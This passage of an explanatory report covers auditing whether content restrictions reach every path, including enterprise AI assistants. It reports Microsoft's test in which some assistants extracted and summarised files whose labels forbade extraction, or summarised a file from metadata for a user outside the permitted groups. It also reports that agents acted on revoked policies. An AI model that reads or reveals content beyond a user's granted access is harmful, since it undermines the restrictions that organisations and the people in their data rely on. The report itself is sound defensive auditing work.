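Software can search the answers for the reference codes and amounts, but it will miss leaks that are worded differently. In the same testbed, an automatic check for short exact answers detected only 51.8% of the cases that human readers judged to be leaks. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the answers that the software marks as clean.

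The auditor should save everything on the screen, including citations and any text before the answer. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, when running GPT-5.4, displayed a short introduction before every final answer, while the API returned none. Such an introduction could reveal the restricted resource's title even if the final answer is a refusal.

Logs can expose faults that don't affect the answer. Shaw deliberately made the checkpoints drop parts of some requests. In 97 of 217 such cases the decision stayed the same, and only a comparison of the recorded requests revealed the fault. If a log shows that an assistant opened the Ostrel memo and then said it knew nothing about the memo, the restriction failed before the model wrote its reply, and the assistant might reveal the figure when asked the next question.

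### Microsoft's test of four assistants

On May 18, 2026, Microsoft tested whether four assistants could use files in SharePoint. It asked each assistant to summarise a named file, gave it a link to the file, and changed the file's protections between tests. This table shows eight of the conditions.

| Condition | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
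|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| User has access, no label | Access | Access | Access | Access |
| Label, and a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Access | Access | Access |
| Encrypted label, user has access | Access | Does not decrypt | Does not decrypt | Does not decrypt |
| Encrypted label, and a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Does not decrypt | Does not decrypt | Decrypts a "content preview" |
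| Encrypted label forbids extraction, file open in Excel | Blocked | Extracts and summarises | Not applicable | Extracts and summarises |
| Site limited to certain groups, user in one of them | Access | Access | Access | Access |
| Site limited to certain groups, user in none of them | Says the file is not accessible | No access | No access | Says it found the file and summarises it from search metadata |

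The products handled basic permissions the same way. None opened a file that the user could not open, and all opened an ordinary file that the user could. The ordinary file serves as an unrestricted twin because it shows that all four connections worked.

Copilot was stricter than its rivals when a policy blocked it and when the label forbade extraction. But the policy was addressed to Copilot, so whether the other products' results count as failures depends on what the customer meant to restrict. The policy worked if the customer only meant to stop Copilot from summarising the file. A customer who meant to stop every AI assistant would have a parity gap, because three of the four products could still summarise it.

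The Excel test used a different path from the others. The user had the file open, and the assistants worked inside Excel, with ChatGPT and Claude running as add-ins. Copilot would have looked less strict if Microsoft had also tested it in the Edge browser, where by default it can use an open document's text without the right to extract it.

Copilot was the only assistant that could help with an encrypted file that the user was allowed to read. The others could not decrypt the file, which protected its text but would also prevent an authorized employee from getting a summary.

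Claude's result for the site limited to certain groups shows why metadata needs its own score. A user outside the permitted groups learned that the file existed and roughly what it was about. Microsoft attributed the summary to search metadata. Asking about a nonexistent file would have helped rule out the possibility that Claude had instead guessed the contents from the file's name.

Two results suggest that one attempt per condition is not enough. Claude did not decrypt an encrypted file in the ordinary case, but produced a preview when the only listed difference was a policy aimed at Copilot. There is no obvious reason that policy would make Claude more capable, so the files may have differed in some other way, or Claude's behaviour may vary between attempts. In another test, an administrator had hidden a site from general searches, and ChatGPT found a file on it only after several prompts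 that named both the file and the site. If the testers had stopped after the first prompt, they would have recorded that ChatGPT couldn't find the file.

Microsoft did not report how many times it ran each test. One leak is enough to establish a gap, but a "no access" result may come from a single attempt that happened not to leak. For ChatGPT and Gemini, that result may also depend on when a synced connector last ran.

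Microsoft also sells one of the four products, and it tested the other three against its own controls. A rival might have tested how well Copilot obeys other companies' labels. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Chat doesn't recognise sensitivity labels and encryption on data that plugins or connectors bring in from outside sources. The choice of test conditions matters too. In February, *Microsoft Takes Aim at ChatGPT* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) criticised Microsoft for omitting an important site-level control from an earlier argument against ChatGPT. The May test included that control.

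### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a path leaks in a fraction *r* of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts in a row come back clean is:

> (1 − *r*)^*n*

A path that leaks 10% of the time passes a single test 90% of the time. It passes 29 tests in a row with probability 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. So an auditor who wants less than a 5% chance of missing a leak that frequent needs at least 29 runs.

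The same formula shows how large a leak could still be hiding behind a clean result. The 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which *n* clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening:

> *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean runs, with no leaks | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,497 | 0.2% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Sixty runs without a leak therefore mean the leak rate is probably below 5%. An assistant that answers a thousand relevant questions a month could still leak up to about 50 times in that month.

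Small leak rates are hard to detect. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 queries to a system that enforced permissions in application code with a plausible bug, and 0.2% of them leaked. At that rate, a set of 60 tests would find no leaks 89% of the time. The comparison system, which enforced permissions inside the database, had no leaks. There are good reasons to expect it to be safer, but this result alone is weak evidence, because a system with a 0.2% leak rate would also show no leaks in 1,000 queries about 14% of the time.

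Five restrictions on six paths make 30 combinations. At 60 runs each, the audit needs 1,800 runs, plus controls. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the chat services. At that rate, 1,800 runs would take 36 hours. Wang and colleagues also warn that a service's terms may restrict automated use of its chat interface, so the auditor should check them first.

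An auditor can stop testing a path after one confirmed leak, since that proves the statement false. Combinations that don't leak need all 60 runs. The others need them only if the company wants to know how often they leak.

A company that tests many combinations may see some leaky ones pass by chance. If all 30 combinations leaked 5% of the time, each would have a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 tests, so one or two would probably pass. A company with 30 clean results can be more confident about the system as a whole than about any one path in it.

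### Sixty questions to the same cache

The calculations above assume that each run is a new chance for the path to leak, which is often wrong. An assistant that reads Bing's cache can find a page on every attempt if the cache holds a copy, and will fail every time if it doesn't. Sixty questions in one afternoon can show how the model's answers vary, but they give only one observation of the cache's contents.

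Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, separated these two sources of variation. They tested five systems that store facts for AI agents between conversations, giving each system a withdrawn policy and its replacement. They measured whether the store returned the old policy and whether the agent acted on it. Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the old one above the new one in every scenario. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials, so the models' choices varied even though the ranking stayed the same. More trials with the same store would give a better estimate of the model's behaviour but add almost no information about the store.

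Statisticians adjust for this by estimating an effective number of runs. If an auditor does *n* runs in batches of *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a batch are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then:

> Effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If all 60 runs use the same cached copy and are bound to give the same result, *ρ* is 1 and the effective number of runs is 1. If the auditor spreads the runs over six copies, with ten runs each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the effective number is 60 / 5.5, or about 11. The upper bound on the leak rate is then roughly 24% rather than 5%.

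The auditor can fix this by varying what the runs share: planting several test memos, restricting them on different days, waiting for a new sync between batches, and using more than one account. Wang and colleagues rotated their trials among several accounts. When they calculated their uncertainty about consistency, they treated each test question as one unit instead of counting its five runs as separate evidence. An auditor can likewise treat each memo as one unit, because twelve memos with five questions each give much better evidence about an index than one memo with sixty questions.

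Few published studies of retrieval systems handle uncertainty this carefully. *Protection Is Not One Event* reviewed 118 studies and rated 72 as a high concern on this point because they gave single figures without error ranges, repeated runs or statistical tests.

### When to test again

The first tests should begin as soon as the restriction takes effect on any path. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) tested how quickly a searchable document index stops returning items after an operator marks them as withdrawn. No withdrawn items came back when software filtered the results after the search, but when the index did the filtering itself, they came back in about 29% to 48% of the tests run right after the change. An auditor who waited until the next morning might have found no withdrawn items on either path and concluded that both had worked immediately.

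The company with the salary memo might test a few minutes after the restriction, then after 1, 6, 24 and 48 hours. This gives a range for the time to parity. If the last leak is at hour 6 and every run at hour 24 is clean, the path probably closed between those times, though a path that leaks only occasionally could show no leaks at hour 24 by chance.

A clean result can also go out of date, because AI companies change their products often and don't always announce it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT's models respond to users who express delusions. They compared results from August and October 2025, using the same prompts and the same named model on the API. Harmful responses outnumbered helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, but in October helpful responses outnumbered harmful ones by a similar ratio.

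One interface can also change while another stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in November 2025, the model Grok 4.1 Fast gave a pseudo-scientific claim a score of 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In the next round of tests, the API score was still about 75, but the web average had dropped to 5.5. A company that repeated only the API test would have missed the change.

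Repeating the test takes fairly little work, since a program can ask about the planted memos every week on any path that permits automation. The company should also repeat the full audit when it adds an assistant or connector, or when a supplier changes how one works. Each time, it has to update the list of paths first, or the test will leave out the new product.

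## How to make a restriction hold on every path

The right way to close a path depends on why it stayed open. Deleting a cached page won't stop an assistant from relying on an old access list, and faster permission syncs won't stop a page from sending its hidden text to every visitor.

### Telling everyone who holds a copy

An organisation that withdraws a page can delete its own copy, but it has to ask other holders to delete theirs. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, sometimes requires it to ask. Under the rule, reprinted in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026), an organisation that has published personal data and must erase it has to take "reasonable steps" to tell others who process the data that the person wants links and copies erased. The organisation may consider the available technology and the cost.

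Some platforms send such notices automatically. X offers Enterprise API customers two live streams that report when a user deletes a post or makes an account private, and when X suspends an account. X's developer rules give developers 24 hours to delete content that is no longer on the platform, and ten business days to delete everything if they lose access to the API.

Developers have to plan for gaps in the streams. X's notices identify posts only by number, so a developer who kept a post's text without its number can't match a notice to it. X also warns that it doesn't send a notice for every repost of a deleted post. When a user deletes an account, X waits 30 days before sending notices for the individual posts, because the user may still change their mind. A program that listened only for deleted posts would keep that user's posts during those 30 days.

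Developers can catch missed notices by checking posts with X. They can upload the IDs of the posts they hold to X's batch check to learn which ones users have since deleted or made private. They can also look up a single post just before showing it.

None of this affects a copy that somebody scraped. Even a known holder of a copy may fall behind on deletions, as happened with Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit that some people used to find deleted messages. *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* lists Pushshift's trouble keeping up with deletion requests among the reported reasons it lost access to Reddit's API. Cutting off an archive stops new copying but doesn't delete the old copies. In 2024 Reddit published a policy that bars companies that license its data, including AI developers, from using deleted posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License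 Deals Expand*. Socialgist, which resells Reddit data, gives its customers 24 hours to update every copy, including those outside their live systems, according to its *Reddit Compliance Integration Guide*.

These notices go to known customers. California handles data brokers, companies that sell personal information, differently. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that a person sends one request to the state's privacy regulator, without needing to know which brokers hold their records. More than 600 brokers must then collect the request and delete any matching records.

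Search engines accept notices too, but their tools are easy to misunderstand. Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool* lets a website owner hide a page from search results, but only for about six months. To keep it out after that, the owner must delete the page, put it behind a password or add a tag that forbids indexing. Google warns against using robots.txt for this, presumably because a crawler that is blocked from a page can't detect that it has gone. People who don't own the site can use Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool*, but only after the page has gone or changed. Google describes only how the two tools affect its search results, so anyone who uses them should test Google's AI assistant separately.

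In *Bing Webmaster tools*, swany971 (2026) reported that personal information still appeared in Bing's results after it had been removed from the websites. A Microsoft moderator replied that the removal tool compares the user's text with Bing's cached snapshot, not with the extract in the results, and suggested opening the cached page, if available, to find a word in it. But Bing had removed the public link to cached pages 18 months earlier. In *Remove outdated URL/image from Bing Cache*, Kuhlmann (2025) wanted Bing to drop a photo that had drawn a legal warning, and an adviser replied that removal could take up to four weeks.

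A site can notify several search engines at once through IndexNow. According to IndexNow's *FAQ*, one request can report up to 10,000 new, changed or deleted pages. The sender must put a key file on the site, so GitHub could report the pages of a repository that has just become private, but the repository's owner couldn't.

| Mechanism | What it does | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| X's event streams | Report deletions and changes of status to Enterprise API customers | Scraped copies, some reposts, and text stored without its number |
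| X's batch check | Reports the current status of posts a developer lists | Posts the developer leaves off the list |
| California's DROP | Passes one deletion request to all registered brokers, which have 45 days to act | Unregistered companies, and records that don't match the person's details |
| Google's Removals tool | Hides an owner's page from Google Search | The page itself, Google's crawler and other search engines |
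| Google's Refresh Outdated Content tool | Updates the search result for a page that has gone or changed | Pages that still show the material, and other search engines |
| Bing's removal tool | Removes a dead page or an outdated snapshot | Copies outside Bing |
| IndexNow | Notifies Amazon, Bing, Naver, Seznam.cz, Yandex and Yep | Google, and any engine that decides not to crawl the page again |

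Regulators have recorded few failures to pass a deletion on. Sun and colleagues studied 205 decisions on the right to erasure from the GDPR's first five years and found five such failures. In one, the phone company Rebtel kept sending marketing to an email address after granting a request to delete it. But the low count is weak evidence that deletions usually reach every copy, because people notice an unanswered request more easily than a leftover copy.

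### Purging what was made from the copy

A holder that accepts a notice still has to find everything it made from the copy. An assistant may have split the document into chunks, computed embeddings, written a summary and saved earlier answers. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works related to AI agents that keep information between sessions. They found that researchers focus more on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting it or giving it up.

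*Lightfoot* (2026) describes a retrieval system that purges deleted documents more thoroughly. When someone deletes a document, the system also removes the facts it had extracted, clears the passages from memory, drops log entries that cite them and deletes summaries that covered the document. An automated test compares the result with an index built from scratch.

Many indexes would fail this standard. They link similar entries in a graph so that a search can move quickly from one to the next. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) explains that deleting an entry removes its identifier but doesn't rebuild the graph. *Beyond Output Filtering* (2026) tested this in Faiss, a search library. After the researchers deleted 70% of the entries, all 100 searches they audited still compared the question with deleted entries, although the software kept those entries out of the results.

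For most restrictions, this is a minor fault because the person asking never sees the deleted text. It matters more when the law requires erasure or when someone could copy the index and reconstruct text from its embeddings.

Thorough deletion also slows systems down. Sun and colleagues cite tests in which immediate deletion slowed two popular databases by up to 20%. Google Cloud allows itself 180 days to erase every copy of a customer's data.

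Restoring a back-up can undo a purge. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on answers that privacy regulators across Europe collected from 764 organisations. Half of the regulators raised concerns about back-ups. The EDPB, the board that coordinates these regulators, accepts that editing a back-up may be unwise, but in that case it wants organisations to keep a record of deletion requests and reapply them to any system they restore. Without such a record, the museum that deleted a donor's address could put it back online when restoring its website after a failure, and a crawler might save it again.

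### Asking the source at the moment of the question

Just before each answer, the AI system can check the source to confirm that the document still exists and that the person asking may read it. Checking both can deal with copies that remain after a document is deleted and permission changes that reach the system late.

Checking permissions at the source adds load to it. If a company's staff ask 2,000 questions an hour and each draws on ten documents, the assistant makes 20,000 checks an hour, or between five and six a second. Remembering each result for five minutes would reduce the load, but the assistant would again be using permissions that could be out of date, by up to five minutes. Most companies could probably accept that, since the alternative is often a delay of a day.

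Buyers need to ask whether a product checks the source's own permission list or a copy of it. Microsoft describes Azure AI Search as enforcing permissions at query time, but this means checking the copy, which can be incomplete. The service supports 1,000 permission entries for each SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that it may not enforce any beyond that. Microsoft also offers a live SharePoint source for the service, which follows SharePoint's own access rules without extra configuration.

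Microsoft's white paper on rival assistants recommends that they check permissions when a user asks a question, check again for cached items, and quickly purge or re-encrypt cached content when someone loses access. A Microsoft Azure index that relies on copied permissions would not fully meet these recommendations.

A live check can also fail because the system it depends on is down. If Azure AI Search can't evaluate a document's sensitivity label, it returns an error and no partial results, according to Microsoft. Because it refuses by default, an outage stops searches even for people who are allowed to see the documents. However, the service uses the labels as they stood when the indexer last ran, so it can apply an outdated label even when everything is working.

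### Withholding content at the server

If a restriction exists only on the screen, the server should withhold the content. The university that hid a download button should have its server refuse requests for the exam paper until the exam begins. Publishers can likewise use a server-side paywall, though they may lose some search traffic.

The server can also refuse to give an AI tool the text of a document that the user is allowed to read but not copy. In its white paper, Microsoft recommends that AI tools show no preview of an encrypted file when the user lacks the right to extract its text, and that they treat this as "a hard boundary, not a UI choice".

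Withholding a file fails if the server can still send it another way. The university might block downloads of the exam paper but forget a program that makes preview images, or an old API that its phone app still uses. Each may read the stored file under its own account.

### One policy service, with refusal by default

A single policy service can cover every route to a resource. Before a feature releases anything, it sends the service the user's identity, the resource and the intended use, and the service allows or refuses the request. A law firm that wants to keep AI away from client files can then change one rule instead of finding a setting in every product.

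The features must not be able to skip that step, as one of Shaw's four checkpoints did for some unusual inputs. A safer design has the document store reject any request without a fresh approval from the service, so that a feature nobody has connected to the service gets no documents.

Azure AI Search's autocomplete and suggestion features don't currently work on indexes that use sensitivity labels. These features suggest words from the index as a user types, so without a label check they could reveal the name of a confidential project, though Microsoft doesn't give this as the reason for the limitation.

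Under the same approach, GitHub would have kept its command-line agent out of any repository with an exclusion list until September 2026, when the agent began to obey the lists. Only customers with lists would have had to wait for the tool, and some might have deleted their lists to get it sooner. An organisation that refuses by default therefore needs to make new features obey its restrictions quickly, or its staff will look for ways around the rule.

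An outage in a shared service can stop every feature, and one wrong rule can open every path at once. The service also can't protect a copy that belongs to another company, or a file on a programmer's laptop if an agent there can read the disk directly.

### When nobody can recall the copy

The organisation cannot delete some copies, such as those on strangers' computers or in Common Crawl's uneditable archive files. It can still make these copies less useful and warn the people they could harm.

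Passwords and keys come first, because anyone who finds a working one can use it immediately. Lasso advises companies to replace exposed keys. Revoking the old key before issuing a new one interrupts any program that depends on it, but issuing the new key first leaves the exposed one working in the meantime. If strangers may already have the key, the company should usually revoke it first, because a short interruption is less harmful. It should also search its logs for any use of the key since the exposure began.

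An organisation can't replace a home address, so it has to tell the person what remains. The museum could write to its donor:

> We took down a page containing your address on 3 March. A search company deleted its saved copy on 9 March. One public archive still has the page and has declined to remove it. We last checked on 12 March and will check again on 12 April.

This is more useful to the donor than a promise that the museum has "removed" the address, and it is safer for the museum. In 17 of the 205 decisions that Sun and colleagues studied, organisations had told people that they had erased data when they had done nothing.

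The museum can't identify everyone who reused the page, so it should also publish a list of the remaining copies. A developer who built a dataset from the museum's website could then remove the page from the dataset. The list can name the holders and the kinds of copy but leave out exact locations, which would lead other people to the address.

### Time to parity, worked through

Time to parity is the time between a restriction taking effect on the first path and taking effect on the last. Suppose the museum takes down the donor's page at hour 0 and purges its website's cache at hour 6. The staff assistant's index updates at hour 26. The museum's booking agent has a tool that reads a saved export of the website, and nobody corrects that tool until day 40.

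| Path | Restriction takes effect | Hours after the first path |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Hour 0 | 0 |
| Website cache | Hour 6 | 6 |
| Staff assistant's index | Hour 26 | 26 |
| Booking agent's tool | Day 40 | 960 |

> Time to parity = 960 − 0 = 960 hours = 40 days

The web team closed its ticket at hour 6, so the museum's records show a repair finished on the first day. The median closing time, 16 hours, would also look good. But time to parity is 40 days, because the slowest path determines it.

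A release check would have caught the problem, because nobody may close the ticket until a tester has tried to get the address through every listed path. At hour 6, the tester gets the address from both the index and the booking agent. The index will update automatically the next day, but the agent's tool needs a developer, who takes two days, so the last path closes at hour 54.

The release check works only if the tool is on the list. If it isn't, a weekly test that starts by updating the list could find the tool on day 7, and the same two days of work would close the path on day 9. The table assumes that visitors ask the booking agent about the donor twice a day and that the agent always gives the address.

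| What the museum does | Time to parity | Answers that reveal the address |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the ticket at hour 6 and tests nothing | 40 days | 80 |
| Finds the tool in a weekly test | 9 days | 18 |
| Finds the tool in a release check | 54 hours | 4 or 5 |

The museum should run the same check before it launches a new agent or tool, using its list of everything it has restricted. Otherwise a tool launched on day 50 could reopen a gap the museum closed on day 40.

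A release check keeps tickets open longer, which may make the web team look slow. The museum can record two dates on each ticket, one for the page and one for the last path, so that the team gets credit for quick work without hiding how long the other paths took.

Time to parity also leaves out any delay before the first path closes. If the museum ignored the donor's request for three weeks and then closed all four paths within an hour, its time to parity would be at most an hour. The ticket should therefore show when the request arrived. If nobody can close a path, the ticket should list it as open, with the date of the latest test, because omitting the path would make an unfinished removal look complete.
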